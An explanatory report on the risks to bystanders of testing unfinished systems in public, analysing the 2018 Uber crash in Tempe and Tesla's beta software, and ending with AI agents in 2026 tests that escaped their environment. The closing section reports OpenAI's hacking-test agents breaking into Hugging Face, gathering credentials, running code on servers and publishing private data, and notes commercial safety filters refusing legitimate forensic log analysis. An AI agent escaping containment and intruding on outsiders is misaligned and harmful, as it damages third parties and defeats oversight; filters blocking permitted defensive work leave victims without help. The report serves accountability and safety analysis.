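# Testing unfinished AI systems in public: the risk to people who did not agree to it

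## What a public test is and who is exposed to it

A public test means running an unfinished system where it can affect outsiders, at least partly to improve or assess it. Developers of self-driving cars have run such tests on ordinary streets for more than fifteen years. More recently, tests of AI agents have reached the computers and accounts of people who had nothing to do with the tests. In both fields, most of the people a failure could hurt have not agreed to the test, and many do not know about it.

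A third party, or bystander, is someone a test can harm who is neither running it nor taking part in it. The developer is the organisation that builds the system and runs the test.

Whether a test is public depends on where the system can have effects, whatever the developer intended. A developer who tests a self-driving car on a city street plans to test it in public. The developer of an AI agent usually intends to keep the test inside a restricted computer system, called a test environment. But if the agent can reach other people's machines through a gap in the restrictions, the test was public from the start, even if nobody had noticed the gap.

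### The systems and the people who watch them

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives and must watch the road throughout, though the car may give sustained help with steering, speed or both. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does all the driving. A Level 3 system relies on a person to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself but works only within operating limits, which are the roads, speeds, weather and times in which it may run. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain". A Level 5 system has no such limits.

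A safety driver is someone the developer employs to watch an automated driving system during a test and take over when it fails. Under SAE International's rules, a system's level of automation depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, so a Level 4 system in a test car remains Level 4 even with a safety driver ready to brake. A roadside observer therefore cannot tell the level by watching the car.

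An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software, accounts or communication channels. It might log in to a website, run code or send an email. "Pursues" is shorthand here. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents, likewise uses such verbs for computational processes without attributing human-like intentions to the software.

### Why developers test among strangers

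Much early testing takes place on closed tracks and in simulators, but these contain only what somebody thought to put in them. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, give the example of a car from the Google project that became Waymo, which came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. They argue that no plausible simulation would have included her, yet a car on general sale will have to handle such scenes safely. Simulators also go out of date as streets change. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethical Tension Between Occupant and Non-Occupant Safety*, point to rental e-scooters, which spread through cities within a few years. A simulator built before then would not have included them, though they are quick and hard to see from the road, and their riders often follow neither the rules for motor vehicles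 nor those for pedestrians.

For this reason, much road testing consists of gathering data about road conditions, traffic, pedestrians and passengers' reactions. The data has commercial value, and companies tend to keep it to themselves. Goedicke and colleagues observe that, as a result, several companies may run similar tests, and the public bears the risk of each.

All this shows that some learning has to take place among strangers, but not how much a developer should finish on a track first, how fast the car may go, or who should supervise it. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, compare public testing with vaccine testing. Even at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic, they write, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to test a vaccine's safety during or after its general release. The comparison is imperfect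 because vaccine trials recruit volunteers, while a developer testing on a public street cannot limit the people there to volunteers.

Agents raise the same problem of realism. A mock online shop contains only the errors its builders imagined, while the live internet has outdated pages, odd login screens and people who reply in unexpected ways. But an agent's developer can reproduce more of its surroundings in a test than a car maker can, because a copied program behaves much like the original, while a street rebuilt on a test track lacks the people who use the real one.

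### Who decides, who gains, who may be hurt and who pays

Someone who drives an ordinary car to work chooses to make the trip, benefits from it, bears the risk of harm and pays for the insurance. A public test can divide these roles among people who never meet. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) begins the analysis of a risk by sorting the people concerned into decision-makers, beneficiaries and those exposed to the risk. One person can hold more than one role, and the next step is to look for ethically problematic combinations. The obvious case here is someone who is exposed to the risk but has no say in it and gains nothing from it. Hansson's three roles need a fourth, the person who pays, because a victim who receives no compensation has in effect paid part of the cost of the test.

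| Person | Decides | Gains | May suffer | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Nothing | Safer streets later, perhaps | Injury or death, with no vehicle for protection | Any loss that nobody compensates |
| Driver of another car | Nothing | Safer roads later, perhaps | Injury or death, with some protection from the car | Any loss that insurers do not cover |
| Paying passenger | Whether to get in | A ride today | Injury or death | The fare, and any loss that nobody compensates |
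| Safety driver | When to take over | Wages | Injury, death or prosecution | Lost earnings and legal costs, unless the employer covers them |
| Owner of a server that an agent reaches | Nothing | Usually nothing | Intrusion, an outage or lost data | Staff time and repairs, at least at first |
| Person whose records are on that server | Nothing | Usually nothing | Loss of privacy, or fraud | Their own time, and any money they cannot recover |

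The developer decides whether each of these tests goes ahead and benefits from it most directly. In some places, the developer shares that decision with an authority that issues permits.

The passenger and the safety driver take part in the test, so they are not third parties. A passenger can learn about the risk and decline to ride, but Goedicke and colleagues note that no company could ask everyone the car might pass whether they accept the risk. The safety driver has accepted the job, but it carries unusual legal exposure. After an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

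The pedestrian and the other driver do stand to gain from testing, but the gain is remote. Goedicke and colleagues think automated cars could eventually bring the public huge benefits. In the meantime, they argue, the public bears only the risk while the companies collect the knowledge, and they want companies to share test data to partly make up for this. A pedestrian in Tempe would also benefit just as much from safer cars in later years if the developer had tested them in another city, so the benefit gives that pedestrian a reason to want testing somewhere but little reason to want it nearby.

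Commercial incentives can widen the gap between passengers and people outside the car. Borenstein and colleagues point out that passengers, unlike people on the pavement, are a car maker's likely customers, and that a car can more easily collect data about the people inside it. They quote a Mercedes-Benz manager who advised that, if only one death could certainly be prevented, the car should "save the one in the car". They also quote the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who asked pedestrians to be lawful and considerate around automated cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the technology's great promise had been to end traffic deaths without retraining everyone else. A few public remarks are weak evidence of what engineers build, but they show how easily responsibility can shift to the person outside the car. Cyclists had particular reason to worry. One researcher whom Borenstein and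 colleagues cite called bicycles probably the hardest detection problem for automated vehicles.

The last two people in the table have less chance than the pedestrian of noticing the test and avoiding it. A pedestrian may recognise a test car by the sensors on its roof and hang back, but the owner of a server may see only a login that looks like any other. A person whose records are on the server, such as a clinic's patient, depends on the owner to notice the intrusion and tell them, and may never have heard of the developer.

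### When the product is also the test

Testing of consumer driving software continues after sales begin. Tesla first released Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, as a "beta". KQED's *Apple Engineer Killed in Tesla Crash Was Playing Smartphone Game, NTSB Says* reported that the company explained it was still testing and improving the system. Millar and Heppner write that a beta, in the software trade, is a nearly finished program that many users need to try under real conditions, on the understanding that it still has bugs. When the program steers a car, those bugs can injure people who never installed it.

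Millar and Heppner conclude that most of Tesla's automated driving features stayed in beta for years and so were, by definition, being tested on public roads. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had already reached the same view of the software Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving". It wrote to the federal road-safety regulator that by releasing the software, Tesla "is testing on public roads a highly automated AV technology", with limited oversight or reporting requirements (NTSB, 2021).

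Tesla, by contrast, classed the same software, "Full Self-Driving Beta", as a Level 2 feature in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which covered 362,758 cars. The driver was responsible for the car, had to supervise constantly, and agreed to this before first using the feature. The recall concerned four situations, including yellow lights about to turn red and turn-only lanes from which a car might continue straight. After the regulator raised concerns in January 2023, Tesla disagreed with its analysis but agreed to send out a software update, and said it knew of no injuries or deaths connected with the problem. The episode was both an ordinary product recall and a round of testing, in which the regulator found faults in software already in use on public roads and the next version was to correct them.

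The difference between testing a product in public and simply selling it is one of degree, because every manufacturer learns from its products in use. It depends on how much the maker still expects to learn about dangerous behaviour, and on how much safety depends on a human catching the mistakes. By both measures, Tesla's "beta" software, which steers through city traffic, is close to a test. Using these measures also keeps the definition of testing from covering every electrical product.

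A car's level of automation does not settle whether its use is a public test, because the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do. Two cars could make the same mistake at the same crossing, one as a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver and the other as a Level 2 product with its owner at the wheel. The owner has paid for the system and does the safety driver's work, but Millar and Heppner found no sign that Tesla's customers had received formal training for it. They also cite reports of 736 crashes involving Tesla's systems between 2019 and 2023, 17 of them fatal. Without the number of miles driven, that count does not show whether the systems were more or less dangerous than human drivers, but it does show that people were exposed to real risk.

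The California DMV (2025) ruled in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for features that could not drive a car autonomously. Tesla had already switched to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" by then. It later avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (California DMV, 2026). A more accurate name helps the buyer, but people in other cars do not see the marketing.

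Products other than cars can also double as experiments. Millar and Heppner describe a 2014 study of 689,003 Facebook users in which the company reduced the number of positive or negative posts they saw, to test whether moods spread through a social network. The researchers said users had consented by accepting the site's data policy, but critics rejected that claim.

### From the first permits to 2026

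Nevada passed the first US state law on self-driving cars in 2011 and licensed a Google test car the following year. In 2013 the federal regulator advised states to allow such cars on the road only for testing, and in 2014 California began to issue test permits. Accidents soon followed, involving both commercial products and prototypes. Between May 2016 and March 2019 the NTSB investigated four crashes of cars in partial automation mode, three of them fatal. In November 2017 an automated shuttle had a minor collision in Las Vegas on its first day of service. The attendant on board could not easily reach the manual controls. The Tempe crash came four months later and was the first fatal crash involving a test vehicle controlled by an automated driving system still in development.

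Testing continued, and some of it became commercial. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, and Tesla gave its "Full Self-Driving" beta to a first group of customers. Tesla started its own robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. In July 2026 the company said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. That is the company's own description, and the distance is far too short to reveal a risk of death. A month later the Austin fleet appeared to be running fully autonomously, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Consumers also continued to use supervised software on the road. In October, Lambert (2026)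 reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Tesla with its driver assistance switched on had crossed a highway median and killed a man.

Agents went through similar stages in about three years. In the spring of 2023 hobbyists began running free programs, such as AutoGPT, that let a language model plan and act in a loop. Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, as a "public beta". OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a web-browsing agent it called a "research preview". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* documents 30 widely used agents and a rise in web searches and scholarly papers about agents. In 2026 agents under test got into outsiders' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

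## The 2018 Tempe crash: how each protection for the pedestrian failed

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo XC90 hit and killed her. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the automated system that was driving it. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel. The main source is the NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which is based on the car's sensor records, its cameras and interviews with Uber's staff.

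Several protections were supposed to keep Herzberg safe if the software made a mistake. The software and a separate system that Volvo had installed at the factory could both brake in an emergency. The safety driver could take over. Uber could check that its safety drivers were watching the road, and the state could refuse to allow a test with weak safeguards. None of these protected her, and Uber had weakened or switched off some of them while relying on the safety driver to step in.

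### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and she was about ten feet out from the kerb of the central median. The software tracked her continuously from then on but repeatedly changed its classification of her.

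| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
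| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car slowed slightly shortly before the crash because it was going to turn right at the next junction, not because of the pedestrian.

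The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal", the kind of journey such an object usually makes. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions and treated it as newly detected.

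Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software seldom kept enough of her past positions to detect this. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it reclassified her as a vehicle and discarded her earlier positions, leaving a single point with no movement. By 3.9 seconds, it had kept that classification long enough to detect movement, but it assumed that a vehicle would follow its lane, so it predicted that she would continue straight along the neighbouring lane, beside the Uber. Then it reclassified her again. Neither prediction crossed the car's path, so the software did not slow the car down. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her on the right, assuming she would stay where she was. By 1.2 seconds, she had walked too far for that to work.

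### A street with no jaywalkers in it

The software never classified Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle at night, as a pedestrian. In November 2019, when the NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents on the crash, Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. That slightly oversimplifies the design. The software gave no goal to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk, but it could still project a crossing from the person's speed if it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did for Herzberg.

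Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Safety drivers told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers during tests, and Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. Its software, however, had no planned way of handling jaywalkers. Relying on the driver for this can be reasonable while a system is unfinished, provided the driver is reliable or there is a backup.

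### The second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact the software found that a collision was imminent. It then held back from braking for one full second.

Uber had designed this pause, which it called "action suppression", because it was worried about false alarms. An unfinished system often detects hazards that are not there, and braking hard for them endangers the traffic behind. The pause applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over. But no alert sounded when the pause began, so the safety driver had to notice the emergency unaided.

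After the one-second wait, the car was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to react.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what would have happened without the pause. Based on those speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the suppression began. After the crash, Tempe police found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. At that rate, a car doing 43 mph stops in about 68 feet. If the brakes had taken effect instantly, the Volvo would have stopped just short of the pedestrian. If they had taken a fifth of a second to take effect, it would have hit her at about 15 mph instead of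 39 mph.

Removing the pause would not have been enough, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up also had to change. The software let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. It would still have hit the pedestrian at a little over 30 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and quadrupled the permitted rate of build-up.

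The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre can make technical sense in a system still in development. It objected to Uber combining this pause with a system that did not brake just to make a crash less severe, when the company had also reduced its other safeguards.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The car already had one of those safeguards, a system called City Safety that came with every XC90 of that model year. It could warn the driver of obstacles ahead, including pedestrians and cyclists, and brake if the driver did nothing. It worked when a person drove the test car but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took over.

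Uber and Volvo told investigators that Uber's self-driving system and Volvo's City Safety could not run together. Their radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two competing commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority. Switching off City Safety broke no federal rule, because US safety standards did not require automatic emergency braking.

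Volvo simulated how City Safety would have performed, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 runs the car missed her because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo's model assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. The car was also travelling at 43 mph, the top of the system's range for pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better evidence by re-creating the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard 2017 XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

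Herzberg would probably have had a better chance if an equally distracted private owner had been driving an ordinary XC90 up the avenue that night. The test added a new source of error to the street and removed a protection that the same model of car normally gives to people outside it. The NTSB said, more cautiously, that in some respects Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced.

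### How much time a watchful driver had

With the automatic protections gone, only the safety driver could protect the pedestrian. Whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash can be calculated, but the published calculations understate the time available.

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. The NTSB took this as the realistic starting point, since drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lanes. By then she had just entered the lane to the car's left. From 44 mph, braking at 0.92 g, the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. The NTSB subtracted this from the time to impact and concluded that a driver had 1.9 seconds in which to start braking. (The subtraction actually gives 1.8.)

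The flaw is that 3.9 seconds is the time a car takes to cover the distance without braking. A braking car covers less ground in each second than the one before, and over the whole stop it travels only half as far as it would have at full speed. The sounder method is to work in distance:

- Speed: 44 mph is 64.5 feet per second.
- Deceleration: 0.92 g is 29.6 feet per second squared.
- Stopping distance: speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6), which is about 70 feet.
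- Distance left for reacting: 243 − 70 = 173 feet.
- Time left for reacting: 173 ÷ 64.5, or about 2.7 seconds.

At the car's recorded speed of 44.8 mph at that point, the margin is 2.6 seconds, about 40 per cent more than the published figure. The extra time matters for a person surprised in the dark. The same method gives about 4.3 seconds from the first radar detection, at 350 feet, compared with the NTSB's 3.5. The correction strengthens the investigators' conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The driver did not need to stop completely, since slowing down would have given Herzberg more time to cross.

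A driver could probably have seen Herzberg in time, although Vasquez told police that she "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In the dashcam video, which Tempe police released three days after the crash, Herzberg emerges from blackness about two seconds before impact, but the camera recorded a much darker street than a person would have seen. Four nights after the crash, police placed an officer in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, at the edge of the road. Another officer, driving the same Volvo, could see the first officer from 637 feet away. That driver was moving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the distance is generous, but it is well over twice the 243 feet that a driver needed. NTSB investigators also found nothing that would have blocked the view.

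### What the safety driver was doing

An inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez's face. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

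Accounts differ on what the safety driver was looking at. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was watching it on her personal phone. She had told its investigators that she was using the tablet on which safety drivers logged events, but the tablet's records ruled this out. By 2023, NHPR reported, her lawyers were saying that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee. The camera did not capture the phone she was looking at, so the video does not settle the matter. If the lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but the distraction came partly from her employer.

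Nothing in the operator's employment record suggested a problem. She had finished Uber's three-week training and had completed this loop 73 times with the system in control. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, thought the 73 uneventful trips helped explain the crash. In a statement attached to the report, he blamed automation complacency, the tendency of people to become less watchful when they supervise a machine that seldom fails. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and refused to call it an accident. Complacency helps explain why Vasquez, who knew the rule against phones, felt safe enough to break it lap after lap, but it does not fully explain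 setting up a phone before the shift, as the NTSB believed Vasquez had done.

### One person in the car and few checks on them

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet, removed the second person and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told investigators that this was an operational decision, which allowed it to run more test cars. Vasquez had started her training as the second person and switched to driving alone that October, about five months before the crash.

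After the change, the remaining person had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. There was also no second person in the car who could have spotted Herzberg, and whose presence would have made it awkward to watch television at the wheel.

Uber could have used the inward-facing camera already in every car to watch the driver in place of the missing colleague. But supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Even with these occasional checks, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Its rules classed using a phone at the wheel as a critical offence that led to dismissal, yet it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the others. Catching that many drivers with so few checks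 gave Uber reason to suspect that others were also using their phones.

No one at Uber's self-driving division was responsible for connecting these facts. The division employed more than 1,000 people, including 254 safety drivers in Tempe, but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations did that job on the side, with no experience in safety management. Uber also had a policy of drug testing before hiring, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez never took a test, even on the night of the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found no evidence that drugs or fatigue affected her, but the missed tests show how loosely the company enforced its policy.

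Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, a passer-by vandalised a stationary car. In the remaining two, the test car struck something. One car clipped a bent bollard that leaned into its lane, and in the other case the safety driver swerved to avoid oncoming traffic and hit a parked car. None of the 37 involved a car hitting a pedestrian, so Uber could not have learned from them that its software handled jaywalkers badly. The many collisions from behind may mean that the test cars braked in ways that following drivers did not expect, which would fit Uber's concern about false alarms, though the NTSB drew no such conclusion.

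The software's treatment of people away from crosswalks was a known feature of its design. Counting collisions was the wrong way to look for this weakness, because someone responsible for reviewing hazards could have found it without waiting for a crash.

### Herzberg's own part

Herzberg broke Arizona law, which requires people crossing away from a crosswalk to yield to vehicles. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to it. The car's headlights would have been visible to her while she was still near the median. The NTSB considered the level of methamphetamine in her blood a strong indication of impairment. Investigators could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would slow down for her, and they concluded only that drugs had "possibly" played a part.

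But Arizona also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, wherever that person is. The median had an X-shaped brick feature that looked like a footpath leading to the kerb, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash. Landsberg, who insisted that pedestrians share responsibility for their own safety, also gave figures that make such a death easy to foresee: nearly three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, and more than 70 per cent happen between junctions. Uber tested in the dark and between junctions, at up to 45 mph.

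Herzberg's conduct helps explain why she was in front of the car, but it does little to excuse the developer. Members of the public make mistakes, and some of them are drunk, ill or very young. A safeguard that works only for careful pedestrians does not protect many of the people who most need it.

### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB found that the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber contributed by not adequately assessing risk, overseeing safety drivers ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, and it traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed while impaired and that Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee testing. The department required no application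 from developers who kept a person in the car.

Visual Expert, a website on human perception, criticized this ranking, calling the conclusions "highly surprising" because the NTSB itself accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The critic reasonably asks why inattention should be the main cause and the design of the job a secondary one, if inattention is the expected result of the job. The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. Attentive driving would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, and the simulations and the track test suggest that Volvo's braking might have too. By that test, Uber's decision to switch off the braking was as much a cause as Vasquez's decision to look down.

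A finding of "probable cause" carries less legal weight than it seems to. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. But to the public, "probable cause" sounds like a verdict, and in this case the NTSB named the person with the least power over how the test was run.

### The criminal cases

The prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter to them, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but gave no reasons. Polk also warned that the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat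 would or should have seen. The decision not to charge Uber removed the conflict of interest, and the case went back to Maricopa County. Polk sent the letter eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*The Wild Wild West of Arizona's Self-Driving Cars*, Arizona State Law Journal, 2021). In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. At the hearing, NHPR reported, her lawyer argued that Uber had failed to take necessary steps and that a crash was bound to happen eventually because the company had left her without a second employee. The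 prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

Both statements are true, but the outcome reflects only the second. Criminal law handles one person's lapse in one minute more easily than a series of corporate decisions made over many months, each for a technical or commercial reason.

### Settlement and claims against public bodies

Uber reached an agreement with Herzberg's family within 11 days. The family's lawyer said "the matter has been resolved" but did not reveal the terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). WBOI (2018) reported that the agreement covered her daughter and husband. Courthouse News found no indication that relatives had sued Uber first. A quick private agreement can serve a grieving family well, but this one also spared Uber a public trial of the family's case and kept other developers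 and their insurers from learning how much Uber had paid.

The family then filed claims against the public bodies that had allowed the test and built the road. In September 2018 they filed a $10 million claim against the state, alleging that Arizona's rush to be first in a technology boom had made its roads unreasonably dangerous (Phoenix New Times, *$10M Claim Blames Ducey, State for Uber Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*). In a separate claim against Tempe, they sought $5 million each for the husband and the daughter, alleging that the brick path had created a danger by leading people to a place where they were not supposed to cross (Insurance Journal, 2019).

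On the first anniversary of the crash, the two sued the city and the state for wrongful death (KTAR, *Family of woman hit, killed by self-driving Uber sues Tempe, state*). The complaint, quoted in Legal Reader, alleged that the state had overseen the testing negligently and had carried out the governor's 2015 order on self-driving cars without sufficiently investigating the safety of Uber's vehicles. Before the crash, the governor's chief of staff had told Phoenix New Times that Arizona would probably not be liable if a self-driving car killed someone. It is unclear whether the family received any money from the suit.

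Governor Doug Ducey had kept regulation light to attract companies and well-paid jobs (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). Eight days after the crash, he suspended Uber's tests in the state. Uber had already stopped testing everywhere, and in May it closed its Tempe operation and laid Vasquez off. The table shows who made the decisions, who benefited, who was injured and who bore the costs.

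| Person or body | Decided | Gained | Was hurt | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The route, the speed, the braking design and the number of people in the car | Test data for a future product | Lost its Arizona testing programme | An undisclosed amount, if the agreement with the family included money |
| State of Arizona | To admit the tests without an application | Investment and jobs | No physical harm | The cost of answering the family's claims, at least |
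| City of Tempe | The layout of the median | Local jobs | No physical harm | New landscaping and signs, and the cost of answering the family's claims |
| Rafaela Vasquez | To look away from the road | Wages | Unhurt in the crash, later convicted | Her job, five years of legal proceedings and three years' probation |
| Elaine Herzberg | To cross there, but nothing about the test | Nothing | Killed | Her life |
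| Her husband and daughter | Nothing about the test | Nothing from the test | Bereaved | Any loss that the agreement did not cover |

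## Tests of AI agents that reached outsiders

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its computer systems. It did not know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI said they were its own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into computers, and the agents had got out of their test environment.

Neither Hugging Face nor the people whose accounts the agents used on the way there had any part in the test. Over the next two months, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed more tests that had reached outsiders, some of whom had not noticed.

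### What Hugging Face found

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security warnings linked several faint signals into one alarm. Over a weekend, the agents had run their own code on the company's data-processing machines, collected credentials (passwords and access keys) and moved through several internal systems. They had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that users download.

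Hugging Face staff worked around the clock. The company fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their own access keys as a precaution. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test, but it had to do this work and left some of it to its users. It did not say how much time or money the response took.

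The investigators first gave the logs, which held more than 17,000 events, to leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines. The company thought the intruder was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a downloadable one without any. In fact, OpenAI had reduced its own models' safeguards for the test.

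Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved logs from an outside computer the agents had used as a base, and it reconstructed the actions partly from those logs. The agents reached no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and they read no customer records except technical data about searches.

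According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into datasets that anyone could open. The loss of customer data was small, but the agents had enough access to do far more damage.

### The week before OpenAI knew

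On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found an OpenAI computer's address in its own investigation. This was a week after the break-in ended and nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

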